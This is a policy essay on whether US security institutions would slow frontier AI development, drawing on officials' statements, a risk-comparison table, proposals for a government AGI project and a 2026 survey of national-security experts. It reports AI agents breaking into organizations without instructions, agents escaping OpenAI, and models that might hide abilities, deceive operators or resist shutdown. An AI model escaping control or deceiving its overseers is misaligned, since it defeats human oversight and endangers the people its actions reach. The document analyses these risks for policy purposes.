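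Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the argument in its most familiar terms on September 23, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, when he said, "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." MeriTalk reported that he was responding to calls for a slowdown, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The phrase comes from the nuclear debate, where many people who opposed giving up weapons alone supported treaties under which both sides gave some up. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. Sanders has also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause. Stanley's objection applies to the bill but not to the joint pause, though he also said the country must keep pushing for dominance, which suggests he would dislike both.

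Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has a different objection: he doubts the danger. In September he dismissed a former Anthropic engineer's warning about human extinction as part of a "doom loop" of fears. He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Better evidence of the danger might change Michael's mind, but not necessarily Clayton's, because Clayton's argument doesn't depend on doubting the danger.

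These officials all serve a president who has publicly rejected a slowdown, and most of them spoke within a few weeks of one another, while he was doing so. Their statements are good evidence of the government's position but weaker evidence of what the institutions beneath them believe. According to Népszava, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, complained that the Pentagon can be very effective at assessing risks but has so far avoided assessing the risk of runaway AI.

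### A Manhattan Project for AI

The case for being first predates this administration. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China, made the most ambitious version of that case in November 2024. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The program would have relied largely on the private sector, giving multiyear government contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

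The commission offered little evidence that such a race was under way. It judged the two countries "neck and neck" across important technologies, with the lead varying by technology, but thought the United States was ahead in AI models, according to The Decoder. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", in an article that ThePrint carried. His example of what a partnership with industry might do was faster permits for data centers, a much smaller step than a secret weapons program. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional complained that the commission summarized the technology competition in reasonable detail but never justified the radical policy it ranked first.

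The plan also ignored how China might respond. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, objected that the plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". But according to the same article, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories, had called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project".

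The commission has since put more public emphasis on denying technology to China. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, now its chair and vice chair, were still discussing the AGI proposal with Axios (2025) in February 2025. That November, the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025) opened by recommending a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* described a proposal to rent controlled chips to foreign users through the cloud instead of selling them. The article also mentioned a classified recommendation on technology competition, including AI, so outsiders cannot be sure that the commission had dropped the AGI proposal.

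In November 2026 the commission proposed independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before Americans use them for sensitive purposes. It also wanted companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), which summarizes the thirty recommendations, mentions no AGI program. Both proposals restrict access, and the chip rule would reserve more capacity for American AI.

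In a 2026 paper published by the commission, Luong argues that controls on the chips used for training may not stop China from gaining an advantage by using AI across its factories. Open models need less computing power to deploy, and every factory that uses one produces data that competitors don't have. An official who accepted this might think that a cap on training would give up less of an advantage than it appears to, since the largest model would not decide the competition. But the same official might conclude that the country has to be first in both training and deployment.

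### What it costs to hold back alone

A calculation with invented figures shows why an official can believe that humans might lose control of AI and still prefer to race. Suppose the official counts losing control of AI as a loss of 100 and domination by a rival as a loss of 60. The expected loss from each policy is the sum of these two losses, each multiplied by its probability under that policy.

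| Policy | Chance of losing control | Chance of rival dominance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 15% | 20% | 15 + 12 = 27 |
| Hold back alone | 10% | 50% | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Both sides hold back and can verify it | 3% | 20% | 3 + 12 = 15 |

Mutual restraint is the best of the three policies, and holding back alone is the worst. The official fears losing control most, but holding back alone removes only a third of that danger because the rival may lose control of its own system. Holding back alone also more than doubles the chance that the rival becomes dominant.

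If the other figures stay fixed, holding back alone beats racing only when racing carries more than a 28 percent chance of losing control. At exactly 28 percent, both policies have an expected loss of 40.

Even that threshold is probably too low. An official who decides that American racing is more dangerous will usually think the same of Chinese racing, so the risk that remains after holding back alone should rise too. If that remaining risk is always two-thirds of the racing risk, as it is in the table, holding back alone makes sense only when racing carries more than a 54 percent chance of disaster. More frightening evidence about AI in general may therefore do little to change the official's choice. Evidence that American projects are especially dangerous, or that China does not intend to race, would do more.

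How bad each outcome would be matters as much as how likely it is. With the probabilities in the table, holding back alone becomes the better policy once losing control is more than six times as bad as rival dominance. Someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone, and rival dominance to leave most people alive under a bad government, could easily think it is that much worse. An official whose job is to preserve the American state may see the two as about equally bad, because either could end that state. This makes security institutions harder to persuade to hold back than one would expect from their concern with survival.

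The result depends on several other assumptions. The table leaves out the benefits of AI and the economic cost of forgoing them. It assumes that holding back gives the rival the lead, but a country far enough ahead could slow down for a while and remain in front. It also treats the rival's conduct as fixed, although an American slowdown might encourage a Chinese one.

The biggest assumption is that a verified agreement is available. An imperfect agreement still beats racing as long as the chance that it fails and leaves the state holding back alone is below 48 percent. But each side must also resist the temptation to cheat. If a state raced while its rival kept the agreement, its chance of being dominated might fall to 2 percent. If its own risk of losing control were 15 percent, cheating would have an expected loss of 16.2, slightly worse than keeping the agreement. If that risk were 12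 percent, the expected loss would be 13.2, and cheating would be the better option.

Belief in the danger may therefore not be enough to make a state stop alone, but it helps hold an agreement together once the state has a partner. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of AI arms control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The American officials who reject a slowdown have mostly argued against stopping alone, and have said much less about whether they would stop if China did.

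### How a danger to everyone becomes a danger from the enemy

Supporters of restraint often hope to find that partner by presenting loss of control as a threat to all of humanity, an approach called macrosecuritization. In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears examined why such attempts so often fail.

Sears compared attempts since the 1940s to persuade the great powers that some danger threatened humanity and justified exceptional measures. His cases included nuclear weapons, biological weapons, damage to the ozone layer and climate change. He found that the attempts repeatedly failed, which he attributed mainly to great-power rivalry. They succeeded when the great powers agreed that humanity was in danger and that they should act. When the powers did not agree, concern for national security crowded out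 concern for humanity.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons illustrates the pattern. After the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists and some officials warned that atomic weapons endangered civilization. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, but intended to keep its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Each government saw that the other's proposal would leave it exposed, and the talks failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and soon afterwards the United States decided to develop a hydrogen bomb. The original warning was about atomic weapons no matter who owned them, but within a few years each government was mainly worried about the other's.

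Security institutions make this substitution partly because their legal duty is to one country. When they hear that a technology could kill everyone, they ask who might use it against that country. They know how to deal with a rival government, by spying on it, guarding secrets from it and building more than it does. They have no comparable routine for a danger that their own side creates. The technology is also a source of power, and a state that gives it up for humanity's sake will be the only one to lose that power if others don't follow.

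Clayton's remarks fit this account closely. He called AI a national security issue, which could begin an argument for exceptional measures, but he said the risks came "particularly" from America's adversaries and concluded that the country had to be first. One official's interviews don't prove a theory, but they show how easily someone can treat AI as a serious threat without considering a limit on it.

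There are too few cases to establish a general rule, and some attempts succeeded. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons, and in 1987 they agreed to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The great powers could manage without either, since germ weapons had doubtful military value and industry could replace the chemicals. Security officials say they want frontier AI mainly for its military value. The ban on biological weapons also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. By Sears's reasoning, a campaign for restraint on AI is most likely to succeed after the rivalry between Washington and Beijing has eased, or if both come to see an uncontrolled system as a more urgent threat than each other.

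### What state possession would look like

If the state puts national security ahead of humanity's security, it may still restrict AI severely. Leicht expects it to do so by taking control. Governments have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and he sees no reason why they would leave frontier AI to private companies. Strong encryption was an exception, as the US government failed to stop its spread despite a long dispute. But anyone can copy encryption software, whereas frontier AI depends on chips, data centers and investors that a government can pressure.

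The restrictions would come gradually. A security official would first ask whether people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. The official would then worry that paying customers will find ways around the safeguards or train a competing model on the outputs, and later that spies will steal the model from a poorly guarded data center. Companies can honestly reply only that each of these is unlikely or would take time. Leicht thinks such answers won't satisfy an intelligence official, so each worry would lead to another restriction.

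Those worries are all about the wrong person getting hold of a model, so none of them gives the government a reason to stop building its own. Lockdown can even create a reason to build faster, because a state that relies on superior AI to control AI has to keep it superior. Leicht points out that a state could use its most advanced AI to watch for competing projects and monitor chip use, while pushing ahead to widen the gap.

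Once information about a model is classified, intelligence agencies can claim that only they have the knowledge and secure facilities to make decisions about it, and outsiders cannot check this. Leicht thinks people worried about AI safety would come to regret this. After the attack on Hugging Face, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, helped establish what had gone wrong at OpenAI. He believes many people would feel much worse if an underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency had done this instead. Outsiders who wanted to warn the White House about a future model might find that everyone they needed to reach was in a classified meeting.

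Even by his own account, the outcome he forecasts is not inevitable. He observes that many officials don't want responsibility for AI, and that the government often partly reverses its restrictions after an outcry. He recommends having independent evaluators do more of the testing and keeping civilian agencies involved, which would make it harder for the intelligence agencies to claim that nobody else is competent.

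In 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose earlier plan for the State Department would have capped training, published *America's Superintelligence Project* through their company, Gladstone AI. They considered how a government-backed project could protect itself from Chinese spying and sabotage, contain the AI it built and prevent a few people from abusing it. They still discussed loss of control, but as a problem for the project to manage on its way to superintelligence. The change suggests that the same fear can lead to support for a secure government project as readily as to support for limits on training. It doesn't prove that the brothers had given up on limits, because the two reports answer different questions.

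Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the government bringing AGI development under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. She explains that the president could do this without formally nationalizing any company, by using the Defense Production Act to claim most of the necessary computing power. That would in effect ban frontier training outside the government's project. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

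### Whether a government project could slow down

The same power could serve restraint. At present, an American company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers and staff to another American company. A single project would have no domestic competitor, so its managers could spend three more months on testing without that risk. A government that wanted to cap training would also find one project much easier to supervise than a dozen companies.

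Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to remain able to abandon its original goal if evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time. Several of her seven safety features are designed to make that possible.

- **Early reports.** Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) An emergency channel would carry urgent warnings to the top. Her model is CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959, which cut delivery to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.
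- **Pauses.** Development would have to stop when risks passed defined thresholds. Engineers as well as leaders could start an emergency pause, and the project would need positive evidence of safety before moving to the next stage.
- **A board that can refuse.** Congress would give technical experts the legal authority to reject a new training run or an expansion of what a system may do.
- **Preparation for an agreement.** One team would develop ways to verify international limits on AI, including controls inside the chips. Another would plan for diplomacy with rivals if the project discovered an unacceptable risk.

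A project with all of these features could practice more restraint than any company does now. But a government would probably create it to reach AGI before America's adversaries, as Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, and the foreign race would continue after the domestic one had ended. The board would have to tell a president to stop, based on evidence that few people are cleared to see, while intelligence reports described Chinese progress.

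The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known scientist to have left for that reason, but the work continued. By then the project had money, momentum and other uses for the bomb. It had no board responsible for checking whether the original reason still held, so the precedent shows why a project would need Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards from the beginning, but not that they would fail.

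A better argument for secrecy is that it can reduce proliferation. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research that found that today's companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their models unless they have government help. Each stolen model gives another group the chance to lose control of it. If a pause left the weights poorly guarded, thieves could carry on where the developer had stopped. Good security is therefore nearly a precondition for restraint, and supporters of a limit need the intelligence agencies' help to achieve it.

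But the secrecy that protects models from theft also hides a pause from rivals. In the worked example, mutual restraint beats racing because each side can verify that the other is holding back. China could not easily tell a secret American project that had stopped from one that was weeks from success, and would have good reasons to assume the worst. A security agency might avoid this problem by guarding the weights while letting inspectors see the chips and electricity use, but it would have to reveal part of its most valuable project to its main opponent.

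### Where the two cases disagree

People who doubt that security institutions will restrain AI often use both arguments together, though the two are in tension. In his strategy, under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", Hegseth credited small teams in open competition with America's commercial lead and told the Department of War to copy them. A locked-down government project would remove much of that competition. Officials who sincerely believed that speed depends on competition should oppose state possession, and some defenders of the technology industry do so for this reason.

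They also disagree about who should have the models. Hegseth wants three million military and civilian staff to have the latest ones, and Stanley boasted that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform. The more people use a model, the harder it is to keep secret. An agency mainly worried about theft would want to limit access to a few cleared users in guarded buildings.

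The commission's Manhattan Project is an attempt to combine the government's money and urgency with private companies' talent. It would work as long as the companies and the state wanted the same things. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that such agreement can end quickly, and a government that had paid for the models would have a stronger claim to take them over.

The disagreement that matters most for restraint is over what could change. The argument for being first weakens if China becomes a credible partner, because officials who object to stopping alone would lose their main reason. State possession could survive an agreement with China, since a government might promise a limit abroad while keeping a secret project in reserve. But if the two countries never agree, a single project is one of the few arrangements under which one authority could decide to slow down US development.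 Whether it did would depend on how seriously the officials in charge took the possibility of losing control.

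## How far security officials think loss of control is a danger

Officials rarely say in public how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI. The best evidence of their private views is the survey that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published in September 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the project as IST's partner.

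IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Its questionnaire had more than 70 questions, and 111 people completed it between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 16 of them in interviews. IST offered each participant $150 and kept the answers confidential, so a serving official could respond without publicly contradicting the president.

Of the respondents, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. Over half listed technology or technology policy as a field of expertise, and 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The group is well informed but unusual,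 and the published figures don't separate current officials from former ones.

### What respondents meant by losing control

Respondents' median date for an AI system with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032. Their median date for a system that significantly surpasses humans in every domain was 2038, though twenty people said that would never happen.

IST also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and 87 percent of those who answered put the chance at 10 percent or more. But respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, with clusters near both ends.

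They were much less worried about mass death.

| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33 percent; 87 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more; most gave lower figures, commonly 1 to 5 percent |
| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | A majority said less than 1 percent |

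Many respondents evidently did not take "outside human control" to mean catastrophe. A respondent who put the chance of losing control at 33 percent and the chance of a catastrophe at 3 percent must think that a loss of control would have at most about a one in eleven chance of killing 10 million people by 2050.

Even that is an upper limit on concern about loss of control, because the catastrophe question covered anything AI might cause. A respondent could have been thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen.

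Some respondents seem to have had a gradual process in mind. When IST asked for the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 39 percent included humans slowly ceding agency to AI systems. One person worried in a written comment about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about human skills fading. A government could lose control this way without any system attacking it or resisting a shutdown. This might be very harmful, but it differs from the sudden, permanent loss of control that would make a runaway AI comparable to a hostile state.

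The 33 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how many officials see a threat to the state's survival. A better measure is the 26 percent who saw at least a one-in-ten chance of 10 million deaths, although that figure partly reflects fear of misuse. Defense ministries spend heavily on preparing for events they consider less likely than one in ten.

Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI. Thirty-nine percent were confident, 39 percent were skeptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. IST also asked the 42 people who completed its cybersecurity section whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and about a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The other 48 percent said it depended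 entirely on implementation.

### How much risk they would accept

IST asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, said less than 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to give a limit.

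The survey's most quoted result compares each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe with the level that person found acceptable. 61 percent rated the risk at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) attributes this view to "a majority of national security experts".

The result is based on the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. The published percentages imply that about 25 of them placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 placed it in the same range and 22 placed it lower. The 9 are ambiguous because someone who chose 1 to 5 percent for both answers might think the risk is 1 percent and be willing to accept 4. So about 25 people, fewer than a quarter of the whole sample, clearly thought the risk exceeded what society should accept.

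In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author went further than the survey's figures. She said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, so at least half of them thought AI would probably stay under control. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) kept closer to the figures.

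Still, those 25 people weighed the risk against American leadership in AI, the benefit that officials most often cite for racing, and judged that the risk wasn't justified. They may not support restraint, though, because a person can find a risk unacceptable and also believe that stopping unilaterally would barely reduce it.

### What they wanted done about it

Respondents leaned only slightly toward caution when they were asked to choose between faster AI development and safety. Thirty-eight percent chose a "balanced" approach, 32 percent favored safety, and 29 percent favored speed. Only 12 percent would strongly prioritize safety, and only 2 percent speed.

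They agreed far more on how governments should use AI. Ninety-six percent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 percent said AI should not autonomously control the systems commanders use to direct nuclear forces. Smaller majorities wanted to prohibit AI from starting military action on its own (70 percent), using lethal force without human authorization (56 percent) and carrying out mass surveillance (52 percent).

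These practitioners don't appear to be more cautious than the public about AI and lethal force. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a February poll of Americans, found that 79 percent thought a human should always make the final decision. The comparison is rough, since IST asked people which prohibitions they would propose and Morning Consult asked about a single principle. But it doesn't support the idea that familiarity with weapons makes people warier of autonomous ones.

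Sixty-one percent also wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. Like the prohibitions, such agreements would limit how armed forces use AI, not how companies develop it.

The question that came closest to measuring views on AI development was which kind of system to prioritize. Only 10 percent of respondents chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading AI companies are trying to build. The other three combinations of purpose and autonomy each drew between 22 and 28 percent. This suggests real discomfort with the industry's direction, but declining to prioritize a kind of system is much milder than wanting to stop its development, and none of the published results concerns a cap on training or a halt.

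Respondents also had little faith in international coordination, which a cap would need. It came last when they rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, while 74 percent gave testing and evaluation one of the top two scores out of five and 69 percent did so for technical safeguards. An official who accepts that American restraint makes sense only if China reciprocates, but doubts that coordination works, will probably prefer better testing to a cap.

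The written comments were similarly divided. Some people would move resources toward arms control even if the country lost some raw capability, while others cared most about winning the competition with China. A vocal minority rejected the ideas of human-level AI and superintelligence as unhelpful for policy, and several linked them to companies' need to attract investment. When IST asked what AI could offer humanity, more than half of those who commented named health and medicine, and about thirty people mentioned faster scientific discovery. People with those hopes have a reason to want development to continue, whatever they think of the dangers.

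### How much weight the survey can bear

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recruited respondents for its *AI Risk Barometer* through people it knew, and acknowledges that this probably overrepresents those who already care about AI and its risks. Officials who thought the subject was science fiction also had little reason to spend up to 50 minutes on the questionnaire. IST's public page for the project begins with the statement that AI is "advancing faster than our ability to govern it". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), an earlier paper about warning signs of losing control, shares two authors with the survey.

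If all 111 respondents answered the question about control, about 97 of them put the chance of losing it at 10 percent or more. The views of the people who didn't respond are unknown, but even if everyone else among the 350 people IST invited thought the chance was lower, those 97 would make up 28 percent of the total. The survey doesn't measure the views of the hundreds of thousands of security staff whom IST did not invite, but it does show that more than a handful of people hold this belief.

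Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor those near the top, and people interviewed by IST's staff may have given answers they thought sounded responsible. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the results don't cover British or Chinese officials.

The estimates may also be out of date, because the survey closed on July 15, just before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. Respondents who hadn't heard of AI agents attacking a company without instructions might give higher estimates now, or they might have concluded that the existing system worked because people contained the damage. Finding out would take a second survey. Anthropic also released Mythos 5 on June 9, while the survey was open, so people who answered in July had seen a model that people who answered in May had not.

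The survey is also a collection of personal opinions rather than agency positions. Lawyers, budget officials and political appointees all shape an agency's position, and the president can overrule it. Twenty-five worried people could have a large effect if they hold senior posts, and perhaps none if they are retired.

### What the agencies say officially

American intelligence agencies jointly assess threats to the country each year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) published the 2026 assessment in March, and it concentrates on serious threats "primarily during the next year". *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes three broad categories: homeland threats, technological challenges and a varied group of other dangers. AI comes under technological challenges.

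Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the Director of National Intelligence, came close to naming loss of control when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18. She said it would be critical to ensure "that humans remain in control of how AI is used", and extended this to "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The second phrase describes a danger from the machines themselves, whether or not they belong to an enemy.

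Gabbard was speaking for the intelligence community. The next day, she told the equivalent House committee that her briefing gave the community's assessments, not her personal views (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*).

But the warning was one sentence in a statement that also covered drug cartels, terrorism, missiles, hackers and the Arctic. Gabbard did not say how likely such machines were or how much harm they might do, and she immediately turned to China, which she called the most capable competitor in AI. In securitization theory's terms, she described a danger without claiming that it threatened the nation's existence or asking for exceptional measures. She also proposed no limit on AI, though intelligence directors normally describe threats and leave the remedies to policymakers.

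The written assessment gave AI far more prominence than the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It included a special warning about autonomy in warfare and called for careful human engineering to reduce the dangers before armed forces deploy autonomous systems widely. That is a condition on deployment, like the Pentagon's own rules on testing weapons.

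Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, was more direct. He said in his annual speech in October 2025 that his service had to think about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He added that he was not predicting a Hollywood film scenario and was, on the whole, optimistic about technology. He did not call for a limit on AI development. He presented the problem as something for MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to study, much as the American experts had recommended preparing for rogue AI.

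Canada has also brought its security officials into the discussion. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a one-day workshop that CIGI held in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, explored what the next generation of AI might mean for national security. The workshop was a modest commitment, but it was unusual for a central government department to make one that early.

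### Fear of an enemy's AI, and fear of AI itself

McCallum's worry, and the one in Gabbard's remark about autonomous machines, would remain even if no enemy had access to AI. Gabbard's main example of a recent AI threat does depend on an enemy, because the AI tool did what the attackers wanted. She said that in August 2025 they used it to extort money from governments, hospitals and religious institutions.

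CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared AI with nuclear weapons on June 30, 2026. The comparison shows how powerful he thinks AI is, but it is weak evidence that he fears losing control of it, because people usually fear an enemy's nuclear weapons more than losing control of their own.

Most of what IST's respondents feared also depends on an enemy. Seventy-two percent put adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Only 39 percent included the gradual loss of human agency. Their greatest concern about military uses of AI, however, was that it would make decisions too fast for human commanders to manage, which 62 percent put in their top three. That danger comes partly from a country's own systems, although fear of a faster enemy would lead commanders to rely on them.

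The nuclear specialists worried more about their own side's AI. Of the 42 who completed that part of the survey, 62 percent ranked mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three risks, and the same share ranked people trusting a machine too much under time pressure. These fears would remain even if adversaries had no AI programs. But they concern AI that is wrong, like the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo, rather than AI that escapes control.

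Defense One observed that the threat assessment treats AI less as a separate actor than as a force that shapes the dangers from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. This is a reasonable way to organize a report about the coming year, but it makes loss of control easy to overlook. A system that escaped from an American company would not fit under any of those headings, so perhaps no analyst is assigned to watch for one.

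Both fears came up on June 25, 2025, when the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was working on a bill to require this for human-level AI. Jill Tokuda, another Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a superintelligent system that everyone would then have to deal with. Mark Beall, a witness who co-wrote the plan for the State Department that would have capped training, also warned about losing control.

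The hearing shows that members of a committee focused on an enemy can also discuss a danger that doesn't come from that enemy. It doesn't show that the committee wanted to limit development. Krishnamoorthi's condition applied to releasing a system, not to building one, and the hearing's title implied that the United States should stay ahead. Members of Congress are also freer than intelligence chiefs to raise a possibility their colleagues have not endorsed.

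### Why private worry has not become an official position

Part of the gap between the survey and the official statements arises because IST asked about the next ten years, whereas the threat assessment mostly covers the next one. A 33 percent chance spread evenly over ten years is about 4 percent in any single year. The chance in 2026 would be lower if the danger depends on human-level AI, which most respondents don't expect until the 2030s. An analyst could therefore consistently give the median answer to IST and rank loss of control well below China in this year's assessment.

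But this can't be the entire explanation, because intelligence agencies do warn about slower dangers. Gabbard's statement included a forecast of how many missiles could reach the United States by 2035. Analysts can base such a forecast on launcher counts and production estimates, but they have no comparable method for estimating whether a future AI system will obey its operators. Several of IST's respondents complained that the government can't check AI companies' claims for itself, which Cybersecurity Dive treated as one of the survey's main findings. An agency that has to rely on a company's claims will hesitate to issue its own warning about that company's product.

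Politics widens the gap between what officials say privately and what they say in public. Respondents answered in confidence, but an agency head who publicly described American AI projects as a threat to the nation would be challenging a president who wants those projects to move faster. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, argue in the survey's foreword that the security community has already reached the right conclusion and that its institutions have failed to act on it. This overstates the agreement among respondents, who were divided on how likely a loss of control was and on how much risk to accept. The community has concluded that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons, but it has not reached a conclusion on slowing AI development.

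Better evidence could narrow both divisions. If a government laboratory could show that a model hid its abilities from testers or resisted a shutdown, officials would no longer have to choose between a company's reassurance and a critic's theory. A June 2026 draft amendment on the House Rules Committee (2026) website calls for officials to describe what advanced AI systems can do, including "model autonomy" and "strategic deception", and to run classified and unclassified wargames. These tasks would be part of a national strategy for competing over advanced AI, so the results might persuade officials to race harder. But a wargame in which the dangerous system is American would at least make participants decide who has the authority to stop it.

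Agencies would also need to agree in advance on what they would do with a warning. Respondents repeatedly said that no framework exists for turning an early sign of losing control into a decision. A written threshold, such as a model defeating the controls of a secure test facility, would let a mid-level official raise an alarm without first winning an argument about the future of AI. An intelligence estimate covering the next ten years would also help, because the analysts writing it would have to state a probability and defend it to other agencies.

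An accident might do more to convince security officials of the danger. After the July incidents, The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that hardly anyone had treated the escape of OpenAI's agents as a scandal. The security journal's article took the danger seriously, but suggested stronger federal oversight so that security could keep pace with innovation.

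## What the US government restricted in 2026, and what it left alone

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether alarm among security officials leads the US government to limit AI development or only to restrict access to finished models. Officials had two separate reasons for alarm. In the spring, they learned how quickly a new model could find weaknesses in secure computer systems, which raised the fear that an enemy would use it. In the summer, AI agents broke into real organizations without instructions from anyone, which is closer to a loss of control. If fear of losing control leads security institutions to favor limits on development, one would expect the government to have responded to the summer's events by limiting the building of new models.

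### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in early April but decided not to release it publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected companies access so they could repair their systems before criminals had a similar tool. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed more than 400 security bugs in April with the model's help. By Anthropic's count, about 50 companies found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly two months.

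The NSA reportedly tried the model on its own classified networks. On June 11 Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ..."

Warner's account is secondhand, and the NSA has not said what it found. According to TechRadar, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours but did not necessarily exploit them. Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that taking the remark literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually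 happened*.

Even if Mythos only found the weaknesses, a foreign intelligence service with the same model could have found them too, and its human hackers could have exploited them. An intelligence officer could see this as a threat to the state without accepting any theory about runaway AI.

Warner told the story to argue for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. Such a requirement would be stricter than anything the government had adopted, but it would not limit training.

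### A preview without a license

Nine days before the hearing, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary 30-day preview of new models. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme is narrow because the NSA's classified test measures only cyber abilities. A model that deceived its operators or resisted a shutdown could avoid review if its cyber abilities were mediocre. The White House also ruled out using the scheme as the basis for anything stricter. The section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The White House evidently expected people to see the preview as a step toward licensing and wanted to reassure them.

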